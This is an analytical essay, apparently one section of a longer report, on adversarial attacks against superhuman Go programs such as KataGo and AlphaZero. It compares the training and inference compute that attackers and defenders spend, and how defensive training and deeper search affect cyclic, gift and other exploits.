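By Tseng and colleagues' definition, the victim's relative robustness at the 50% level is at most 4.7%. The 14% figure is the compute the researchers used to train an adversary that almost always wins. Against this victim, the last 1,017 GPU-days, nearly half of the total, appear to have raised the win rate by less than two percentage points. The two earlier win rates seem to rest on only about 50 games each, so the 94% could be several points off in either direction, but the extra training very likely made little difference at 4,096 visits.

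Most of the compute went into the last part of the run, when the victim's search made each training game compute-intensive. The curriculum began with a tiny early KataGo network and worked through eleven networks without search. It then raised the victim's visits, mostly by doubling them, from 2 to 131,072. After 498 million training steps, the adversary had faced victims with at most 256 visits. The remaining 47 million steps, less than a tenth of the total, covered the rest of the curriculum.

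KataGo's own training averaged about 24 seconds of V100 time per game, and the passing adversary's averaged about 19. The cyclic adversary's averaged about 190, even though most of the networks in its curriculum did no search. A large share of the 14% therefore went to computing KataGo's moves, and comparatively little to the adversary's learning.

The adversary also had more to learn at that stage. The expert looked at games from across the run and found that the attack changed as the victims did. Around 220 million steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by a cruder method. It lured KataGo into building one enormous group with few liberties, surrounded it with stones that KataGo could capture at any time, and waited for KataGo to fill one of the group's own last liberties. This hardly ever worked at 4,096 visits. The adversary usually used the ring from about 270 million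 steps, but at first it closed the trap only a move or two before the capture, and search can look that far ahead. It did not learn to make the position hopeless for KataGo at least three moves before the capture until near 500 million steps, and then it began to beat victims that searched.

About half of the attacker's training compute would have been enough to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. The rest of the training targeted victims that used up to 32 times as much search.

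### Opponents it did not train against

Both adversaries are bad at Go. The novice who beat the cyclic adversary also won both his games against the passing one. The website's *Human games* page lists his winning margins as 253.5 and 314.5 points, each of which is most of the board.

Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, because the adversaries struggle even against other versions of KataGo. The passing adversary, which was trained against the final network, won only around 22% of games against a network from about a quarter of the way through training. The cyclic adversary did well against that network but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one.

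The expert thinks the weakest network survives because it plays badly. When it is far ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group that the adversary is trying to capture. A stronger KataGo correctly plays elsewhere, because such moves gain nothing in a normal game. If this is right, the adversary depends on its opponent being skilled enough to skip these moves, which helps to explain how a program that beats KataGo can lose to a beginner. But the expert was looking at games from around 220 million steps, when the adversary was still using its cruder method, so the explanation may not fully apply to the ring.

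The adversary also played two other strong programs that it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which examined up to 40,000 positions per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which ran 80,000 simulations per move. At these settings both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, so both are probably superhuman. The adversary's search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so its predictions would have been wrong much of the time.

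Even the best human players almost never beat programs like Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so 13 wins by an adversary of beginner's rank suggest that the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo. But we can infer very little from them about how much compute it would take to beat either program reliably, since a win rate of 3.5% is far below even 50%. Finding out would require training an adversary against each program. People seem to transfer the attack to other programs much better than the adversary does. The researchers' expert learned it from the game records and used it to beat Leela Zero.

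### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had more success in Go than in their failed attempts at chess, where they had trouble getting an exploiter started. They attacked DeepMind's own copy of AlphaZero. Their method closely resembles the one used on KataGo, although the two groups worked independently. Both methods use a search that takes the victim's replies from the victim's policy network.

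An exploiter that started from scratch won between 20% and 40% of games against an AlphaZero victim that ran 800 simulations per move. It did much better with a curriculum, in which it first played AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, which amounts to no search, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the graph more precisely, as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations.

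The strength of that AlphaZero is uncertain because it never played a person or KataGo, and nobody outside DeepMind can run it. Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparing the program with three opponents whose strength is better known. The comparison with GnuGo, an old program, puts it among the top 300 or so human players, and the one with another program, Pachi, puts it somewhere between the top 100 and the very best. The third comparison, through earlier versions of AlphaGo, makes it slightly stronger than Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. It may have been superhuman, but the evidence is much weaker than for KataGo at 4,096 visits.

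The paper doesn't report enough about training to calculate a compute ratio. It lists the hardware for each experiment, roughly 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play the games and 4 older TPUv2 chips to train the network, but not how long they ran. The exploiter trained for 100,000 steps and AlphaZero for 800,000. That ratio of one-eighth can't be used as the compute ratio, even though 12.5% is close to the figure for KataGo. Steps count only updates to the network, while nearly all the compute goes into playing games, and the amount each game needs depends on how much the victim searches.

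Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to estimate the value of a position. The first learned from the final result of each game, as the original program did, and the second from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second version was stronger, winning about 77% of their games against each other. It was also easier to exploit. An exploiter trained without a curriculum won about 40% of games against it, compared with only about 20% against the weaker version.

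## Attacks on Go programs trained to resist them

After an early version of Wang and colleagues' paper appeared, KataGo's developer began training the program to withstand the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the improved KataGo and built two other defences. One alternated rounds of attack and defence, and the other used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. Each defended program beat the original cyclic adversary almost every time but lost many games to a newly trained adversary.

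### Practising on the trap

Since mid-December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found other versions of the attack and the developer added them. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so one side often captures the ring of stones and the network learns from the result. The same technique had already stopped KataGo from misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence.

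This defence takes very little extra compute, because the special games replace a tiny fraction of those KataGo would have played anyway, though somebody has to find the positions first.

KataGo's defensive training worked against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues report that by May 2023, their adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo's network at 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 when the network played without search. They then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still built rings, but in a slightly different way.

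This attack achieved less relative to its compute than the earlier one on the undefended KataGo, in which an adversary that started from random weights reached a win rate of about 94% at the same search level after 1,206 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more defensive training would eventually raise the compute needed to exploit KataGo to an impractical level.

Tseng and colleagues tested two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. These had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much defensive training as the May 2023 network, measured by training data. The table gives the total compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversary it was fine-tuned from.

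| KataGo network | Adversary | Full cost (GPU-days) | Share of victim's training compute | Games won, by victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 3,378 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,476 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Big | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

The continuous and big adversaries both started from the retrained 2023 adversary, and both build rings. The continuous adversary is named for its training, in which the researchers kept switching to KataGo's newest network for several months. The big adversary builds unusually large, oblong rings.

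Each of these attacks needed less additional training than the last. The retrained original adversary needed 1,155 GPU-days beyond its starting point, the continuous adversary 1,098 and the big adversary 293, while the win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75%. This doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to exploit, since the two later adversaries started with more experience of defended networks and the researchers had improved their settings in the meantime. But there is little sign in these figures that defensive training was on its way to making the compute needed to attack KataGo impractical.

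Luck also seems to matter a good deal. The big adversary never trained against the December 2023 network but beat it in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary won less often, although it had trained nearly four times as long to beat that network. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary happened on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve, and that its long curriculum slowed it down. It makes nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied more. The researchers suspect that the defence had removed many of the other versions.

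### The gift attack

The gift adversary is the only one of these that does not use a ring. To encourage a new kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started from a version of the original adversary saved after 164 GPU-days of training, before it had learned to build rings. They trained it for about 1,700 more GPU-days against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits, and they estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64.

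The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. Without a rule like this, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

1. The adversary has a group that looks dead, with some of KataGo's stones around it.
2. KataGo adds a stone where it gains nothing, so that the adversary can capture two stones at once. This is the gift.
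3. The adversary captures both.
4. KataGo now needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier position, so the move is illegal.
5. The adversary's dead group comes back to life, and KataGo loses far more than the two stones.

Go players call the pattern "sending two, returning one". The mistake is odd because the input to KataGo's network includes a list of the moves that superko forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without that rule. Superko may decide ordinary games so rarely that training did little to teach the network when it matters. The damage comes within a few moves of the gift, and the attack works much less often when KataGo searches more.

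During training, the adversary also learned to prolong ko fights, in which the players take turns capturing single stones, until games reached the researchers' cap of 900 moves. The training code then scored the board as it stood, so an adversary could in principle win by stalling in positions it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began counting games that reached the cap as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty for reaching the cap larger than that for the heaviest normal defeat, and the stalling stopped.

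In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to the program's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The big adversary, after 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, beat the May network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A defender could try to find the next attack before the attacker does. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, each time training the victim against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved victim. They started with the undefended KataGo network of June 2022 as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker.

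In the rounds that trained the victim, KataGo, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The games against the adversary supplied about a tenth of the training data, because KataGo learns only from its own moves and so gets half as much data from each of these games as from a self-play game. In preliminary tests, shares of at least a fifth often made KataGo much weaker at normal Go, while shares of a twentieth or less made it slower to learn to defend itself.

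The researchers recorded the cost of each round in V100 GPU-days.

| Round | Training the victim | Training the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Finding the attacks took roughly 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Several things make that factor imprecise, but none comes close to eliminating the gap. The researchers estimate that about 420 GPU-days of the fourth attack went on an unnecessary step in its curriculum. In the first round, the victim stopped improving at its normal level of search after 14 of its 61 GPU-days, but they kept training it in the hope of a perfect record. The figure of 238 GPU-days for the first attack is an estimate of what a well-configured run would have needed; the actual run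 used 703. In the later rounds, they stopped several attacks because of the budget, well before the adversary could beat a victim that searched deeply.

Each victim, playing at 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, though it rarely won all of them. The final victim also beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. The training made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and at 4,096 visits it lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started as.

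Tseng and colleagues then trained one last adversary against the final victim. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 7,337 GPU-days in total, or 26% of the 28,296 they attribute to the victim. The two totals overlap substantially because both include the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack.

All nine adversaries build rings, but the size and location of the ring vary, as does the shape of the adversary's group inside it. This inside group is very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds, and a compact diamond for the last adversary. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can respond the same way each time by capturing the inside group before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo's network does not seem to generalise this response from one version of the attack to the next.

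### Attackers that had not seen the earlier rounds

The ninth adversary was developed from eight earlier ones trained against successive versions of the victim, an advantage an outside attacker might not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final version.

The first attacker, called the atari adversary, started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. Its name comes from the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It leads KataGo into building a long ring held together by "bamboo joints". In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one space wide. If the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other, so the pairs stay connected. This is normally one of the strongest connections in Go. The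 adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo makes the standard reply, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing any of the adversary's loose stones.

The atari adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days, 5% of the victim's total, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. After about 500 GPU-days, it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the undefended KataGo. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its progress had stalled.

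The second adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days. The researchers call it the stall adversary because it often passes on its first few turns. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096, and more training didn't help.

These two failures at 4,096 visits are the best evidence in either Go paper that a defence can work. The atari adversary made almost no progress with an amount of compute that had been enough to beat the undefended program at that level. Tseng and colleagues warn against reading too much into a plateau, since the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that beat deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that the final victim has weaknesses at high visits, but the nine rounds may have made them harder to find for an attacker that starts from somewhere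 else.

### Is the type of network to blame?

Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation that, if correct, would point to a different sort of defence. He attributed the suspected double counting of a ring's liberties to KataGo's use of a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, he pointed out that adding up liberties this way gives the right total for any group that branches like a tree.

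A network could learn a better method, but it would be more complicated and use up capacity. Wu estimated that fewer than one game in a thousand has a large ring whose survival is in doubt. He was more than 70% confident in this general explanation, which combines local processing with scarce data. He had also tried test positions on three other Go programs with convolutional networks, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

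To test the first half of the explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and lets each patch draw information directly from any other in every layer, however far away. The program learned entirely from its own games, using 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of the compute used to train the June 2022 KataGo. They estimate that it plays just below the best human level at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third largely because it misplayed the Flying Dagger, the opening that KataGo had once needed special training to handle.

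The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, with no retraining, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, even though that adversary loses to beginners. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, a new version won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, the new adversary took 467% as much compute as the transformer, because the original adversary alone had taken about four times as much as this small victim. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about the cause of the weakness, but very little can be learned from it about how much compute is needed to exploit it.

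Tseng and colleagues also built a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White an average chance of winning of about 80%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. A small board should be much easier for a 16-layer network to take in, so this result is evidence against the idea that the transformer fails on full-sized boards because it has too few layers. The researchers do not rule out that a far deeper transformer would do better.

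A small convolutional network, trained in the same way as a check, also lost to the adversary built for the transformer. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the type of network may make some difference.

Another experiment suggests that a network's architecture makes quite a large difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared a purely convolutional network of ten blocks with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformers. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played on from positions in 24 games from Wang and colleagues' collection, where the cyclic attack's ring of stones was already on the board. The original cyclic adversary beat the convolutional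 network in 70% of 720 games and the mixed one in 24%.

This is a real improvement on a narrow test. The adversary had trained against KataGo and could not adapt to the new network, and Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked safe against the unmodified adversary, but it lost 78% of games after the adversary had trained against it. The two sets of games started from different positions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the new network could also prove vulnerable to an adversary trained against it.

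Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would end up owning the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that always predicted 0, favouring neither player, would score 1. The mixed network was no longer confidently wrong about rings, but its predictions were on average no better than always answering 0.

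### Self-play and missing data

Convolution has been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. If the program misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither side tries to capture it, so the games never produce the results that would correct the mistake.

The self-play explanation is attractive, but the evidence for it mostly just rules out another possible cause. Nobody has trained a strong Go program by some other method and shown that it handles rings. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network is slight evidence against the explanation, because it learned only from human games, without self-play, and still lost 70% of the time. However, it was a fairly weak program placed in difficult positions, so it might have lost many of those games anyway.

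Large endangered rings almost never come up in self-play or human games. This was the second half of Wu's explanation, and the transformer's failure does not contradict it. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. His evidence that this rarity mattered was that KataGo's judgement of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months of the special games being added to its training.

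Scarce data also helps explain why adding examples has not made the programs fully resistant. The Flying Dagger is one opening sequence with a manageable number of variations. Rings differ in size, in what lies inside them, in how solidly their stones connect and in how many liberties each nearby group has, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. A few hand-picked positions, or nine adversaries, cover a small part of them. The experiments suggest that the network mostly learns the cases it has seen and some similar ones, rather than a general rule about rings, which would have made those examples enough.

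Training carried over to some extent to unfamiliar opponents. The continuous adversary beat the final victim of the nine rounds in only about 5% of games, although that victim had never trained against it. The first four rounds improved the victim's record against this adversary, and the later rounds did not improve it further. The ninth adversary beat the December 2023 KataGo in 36% of games at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that version.

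Another participant in the discussion with Wu argued that the two explanations are compatible. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to an attacker who uses another corner, learn to defend that one while forgetting the first, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Over the nine rounds, the victim did have to learn the attack again in each new form, as this argument predicts, but it did not forget the old forms, because its training data still included the games from every earlier round.

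### Why blocking one attack doesn't block the next

Although attacking took 18 times as much compute as defending, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, because the defender has to go first. The defender's 282 GPU-days covered only learning to resist attacks already found. A defender working alone also has to find them, which brings the total for the nine rounds to about 5,400 GPU-days. After that the victim stops learning, and the attacker needs just one version of the attack that the defender missed.

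By the same figures, if the victim could keep learning after release, an attacker would spend hundreds of GPU-days on each new variant and the defender could counter it with a few dozen. This supports the updating defences mentioned earlier, at least where the developer sees the games the program loses. KataGo's developer is in roughly this position, since other people find the attacks and he adds them to the training. But each released network stays fixed, and anyone can download it and practise against it.

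Tseng and colleagues also judge the defended programs by a standard that does not depend on compute. They call a program human-robust if there is never a moment when a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately do much better, even if an all-knowing observer chose the moment. Every program they tested fails this standard. An amateur can almost always counter these attacks by capturing the group inside the ring or by not offering the gift. An expert among the researchers also carried out several of the attacks by hand.

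*Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary of the work, states that the new attacks took more training compute than attacks on the undefended KataGo. In GPU-days, that is true of the ring attacks that beat deep search, if their full training compute is counted. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, while the ring attacks that beat defended versions of KataGo at 4,096 visits or more took between 3,378 and 7,337, for lower win rates. The change is much smaller as a share of the victim's training compute, because KataGo's training compute nearly doubled over the same period. The original adversary used 10%, on the later estimate of KataGo's training compute, and the attacks on KataGo's own defended networks used 9% to 13%. Below about 1,000 visits, where KataGo's play is still superhuman, the gift and atari attacks took less compute than the original adversary on either measure.

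The defences probably increased the compute needed for the strongest attacks by a factor of perhaps two or three. The effect is clearest when an attacker has to start from scratch against a victim that searches deeply. This increase is far too small to put an attack out of reach for a small research group.

Tseng and colleagues think full robustness in Go may still be possible. Blocking a known attack takes so little compute that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the important variations. The obstacle is the time it takes to train each adversary, so they would like faster attack methods. They also suggest replacing plain self-play with training against a population of different opponents, which might produce ring-shaped groups of stones without anyone having to look for them.

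### KataGo after May 2024

In May 2024, KataGo began releasing larger networks than those in these experiments. Tseng and colleagues did not attack them, because their modified version of KataGo would have needed extra engineering to run them. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published attack on any KataGo network released since then, and no published test of how well they handle rings. Go programmers discuss much of their work in chat groups, so an unpublished attempt could easily exist.

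KataGo has since gained transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the commercial Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play at about the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Tseng and colleagues had found transformers slower to train than convolutional networks and weaker for the same compute, but that finding is now out of date. The announcement doesn't mention rings, and their experiment is a good reason not to assume that switching to transformers has fixed KataGo's weakness to them.

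Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with. How much compute it would now take to exploit this weakness is unknown. The last measurement, against the May 2024 network, was 293 GPU-days for an attacker who already had the 2023 adversary.

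## Compute spent during the game

The ratios so far compare the compute used for training, which each side does once. Both players also use compute on every move, and the ratio during play depends almost entirely on how much the victim searches.

### The cost of one move

By Wang and colleagues' count, one pass of KataGo's network takes 3.34 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations and one pass of the adversary's takes 7.0 × 10⁸. About half of the adversary's 600 visits per move call KataGo's network rather than its own, so one adversary move takes about

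300 × 3.34 × 10¹⁰ + 300 × 7.0 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.02 × 10¹³ operations

The adversary uses nearly 98% of its compute per move to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo with n visits runs its network about n times per move, so dividing the adversary's compute per move by n × 3.34 × 10¹⁰ gives the ratio of its compute to KataGo's. The table lists this ratio with the cyclic adversary's results against the undefended KataGo.

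| KataGo's visits | Adversary's compute per move, relative to KataGo's | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | about 300 times | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 7.5% | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.03% | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 0.003% | 72% of 50 |

The attacker and victim use equal compute during the game when the victim uses about 300 visits. Results against victims using fewer visits fall outside Tseng and colleagues' definition of training-compute robustness, even though KataGo is already superhuman for part of that range.

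The calculation ignores stored evaluations. KataGo keeps the network's output for each position and reuses it when the position recurs, which its developer says typically saves 20% to 50% of the compute in a search. If KataGo saved half and the adversary saved nothing, the 7.5% would become 15%. The adversary's search also stores evaluations, so the real error is probably smaller. The figure for KataGo without search is less certain, because KataGo can average its network's output over up to eight rotated and mirrored copies of the board. If it used all eight, the adversary would use about 40 times as much compute as KataGo, instead of 300 times. Neither correction matters much at a million visits.

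An attacker can also win while searching less than its victim. The gift, atari and stall adversaries did well with 600 visits against victims with 512, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether they were winning only because they searched more. They kept the victims at 512 visits and cut the adversaries to 64, which gave the adversaries about 6% of the victim's compute per move. The adversaries still won 55% to 91% of their games. With no search, they won 13% to 29%, using about 0.004% of the victim's compute per move. More search doesn't seem to help beyond a point. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and possibly a little worse above that.

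### Why the win rate falls

The cyclic adversary clearly does worse when KataGo searches more, but the drop in its win rate from 82% at one million visits to 72% at ten million could be chance, with only 50 games at each level. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split the search over 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, and spreading the same number of visits over more threads tends to make KataGo weaker.

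Wang and colleagues give three possible reasons why the adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, even if KataGo evaluates the ring no more accurately. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. If KataGo searches far more than it did in the adversary's training, it may also lead the adversary into unfamiliar positions. Finally, KataGo may happen to form fewer rings when it searches deeply, without evaluating them as dangerous.

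The poor predictions account for part of the drop. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Wang and colleagues replayed the five positions with an adversary that simulated some of KataGo's search as well as its network. It found the winning move in two positions by simulating 10 visits and in three by simulating 100, but it needed 100,000 to find it in all five.

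At 100 simulated visits, the adversary needs roughly 60,000 extra evaluations per move, or 6% of the number KataGo uses. Winning those three games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82% to 88%. So some of the protection that search appears to give would disappear if the adversary used a little more compute per move.

### Replaying the decisive mistakes

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's judgement separately from the adversary's by taking games KataGo had lost, returning to the last position where it could still have won, and giving it more search.

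The first ten positions came from games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, lost to an older version of the cyclic adversary. That version had never trained against a victim with more than 256 visits. The researchers' Go expert chose positions in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, because in many others a player can make a threat that only delays the decision. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

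More search didn't steadily improve KataGo's play in one of the ten positions, where it chose the right move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and the right one again at 250,000. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) describes artificial games in which more tree search leads to worse decisions. One reversal in ten positions is weak evidence of a similar effect in Go, especially because KataGo's search is partly random.

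The other test used five positions from games that the finished adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each position, a thousand times as many, and it still chose a losing move in all five. The selection favoured hard positions, since KataGo had already lost these games with a million visits.

The samples are small, at five and ten positions, because the expert had to work through each one by hand. They suggest that search helps a good deal against the adversary trained on shallow searchers, and much less against the one trained on deep searchers.

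### A trap beyond the search

The finished adversary makes the capture unavoidable further in advance than the older one did. In 25 games that the older adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the last chance to save the ring came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the finished adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), and the expert also found the finished adversary's positions more complicated.

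The number of possible move sequences grows very quickly with their length. With 170 legal moves, there are nearly 5 million ways to play the next three moves and about 6 × 10¹⁷ ways to play the next eight. A billion visits can cover only a tiny fraction of the eight-move sequences, so KataGo has to rely on its network to pick out the lines worth examining. In this case the network wrongly rates the ring as safe until shortly before the capture, so the search gets no signal to look further.

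KataGo's search rule, described in the first section, gives an idea of the cost. A move that the search hasn't tried yet gets the score V₀ + k · P · √N, where V₀ is its provisional value. Suppose the current favourite leads by g in value, and ignore its own exploration bonus, which is small after many visits. The search first tries the new move when

N > (g / (k · P))²

If the network gives a move a tenth as much probability, the search needs a hundred times as many visits to try it once. This calculation omits some refinements in KataGo's rule. A long trap may depend on several moves to which the network gives low probability, and each later one arises in a position that receives only part of the total visits.

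Averaging adds to the problem. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies this in chess using UCT, which has no neural network and is a forerunner of KataGo's search. The paper defines a level-k trap as a position in which the opponent can force a win within k moves, counting both sides. In a level-3 trap, for example, the opponent has a move after which every reply allows a winning move.

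UCT recognised traps at level 3 but tended to miss those at level 5 or deeper, even when it examined ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search would have needed. In one position with a level-5 trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. UCT averages the results of many lines, so a single forced loss barely changes a move's value when the other lines look fine. With a level-7 trap, it searched far enough ahead but mostly along the wrong lines, spending nearly 95% of its effort on positions deeper than the trap.

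Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps very unlikely in Go, because the result depends on territory all over the board and rarely on one spot. That is true of ordinary games, but the adversary deliberately produces an exception, a ring that covers much of the board.

Depth is only part of the explanation. Six of the 25 games against the 1,600-visit KataGo had a gap of only three moves, yet KataGo got none of these positions right at 5,000 visits. It got five of the six right at 500,000 visits, and the last took between 1 and 2.5 million. Search can need far fewer visits on a small board. In the 11-by-11 position that Tseng and colleagues built for their transformer, raising the visits from 512 to 2,048 cut the model's mistaken estimate of White's chances from 80% to 6.5%.

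### Attacks that fade and attacks that last

The gift attack's win rate drops sharply above about 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that KataGo has to search the area enough to rate taking the gift highly, but not so much that it finds the group coming back to life a few moves later. The adversary must make moves elsewhere on the board just attractive enough to draw the search away, which gets harder as the search grows. A ring doesn't need this balance because the attack works better the less KataGo searches the ring, and the adversary can put more moves between the mistake and the capture.

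But building a ring doesn't guarantee that an attack will last, since the atari and stall adversaries build rings too. The atari attack's final trap closes only one move before the capture, so a deeper search should catch it. The stall adversary is harder to explain, because its rings look much like the original adversary's.

Training against deep search doesn't explain the difference either. The big adversary and the ninth adversary from the rounds of attack and defence still won about half their games against victims using 65,536 visits, though neither had trained against a victim using more than about 1,000. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the starting point matters, since an adversary that already beats deep search may be less likely to learn a fragile trick. The big and stall adversaries don't fit this explanation well, because both started from a finished ring attack and followed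 a similarly simple curriculum, but only the big adversary remained effective against deep search.

### Inference-compute robustness

These cases differ in what Tseng and colleagues call inference-compute robustness, the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program uses more compute per move. A program's overall robustness is the lowest such rate across all the adversaries one wants to defend against.

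As a baseline, each victim also played a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. The victim's win rate against the copy is an upper bound on its overall robustness, because the copy is only one possible opponent. If an adversary's win rate falls much more slowly than the copy's as the victim's search increases, the adversary is exploiting a weakness that more search does little to fix.

None of the defended programs was strongly robust by this test, because each needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat itself. The defended KataGo networks did fairly well against the gift and atari adversaries.

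Under the usual rating formula, a player rated d points above another wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. Wang and colleagues estimate that an early KataGo network gains about 834 points when its visits rise from 1,600 to 80,000, or roughly 150 per doubling. To give a rough sense of the size of the gap, the last column below applies this gain to an ordinary opponent that starts with the same win rate as the adversary.

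| Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Ordinary opponent with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 | 24% |
| Stall | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 43% |
| Continuous | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 6% |
| Big | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Ninth | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 4% |

The atari and stall adversaries' win rates fall faster than an ordinary opponent's would, and the other three adversaries' fall much more slowly. Doubling the visits may add less than 150 points for these networks at deep search. Tseng and colleagues' transformer gained an estimated 111 points going from 32,768 to 65,536 visits. If a doubling added only 75 points, the ordinary opponent would win 35% in the big adversary's row and 20% in the ninth's, still well below those adversaries' win rates. In the continuous adversary's row it would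 win 25%, about the same as the adversary.

### When more search is worth paying for

Search is a good defence against attacks that depend on a mistake with quick consequences. The passing attack stops working at 32 visits, and any serious user of KataGo already uses more than that. Going from 512 visits to 4,096 takes eight times as much compute per move and almost completely stops the atari and stall attacks. Someone studying a single important position can practically run 500,000 visits, which may well reveal the danger.

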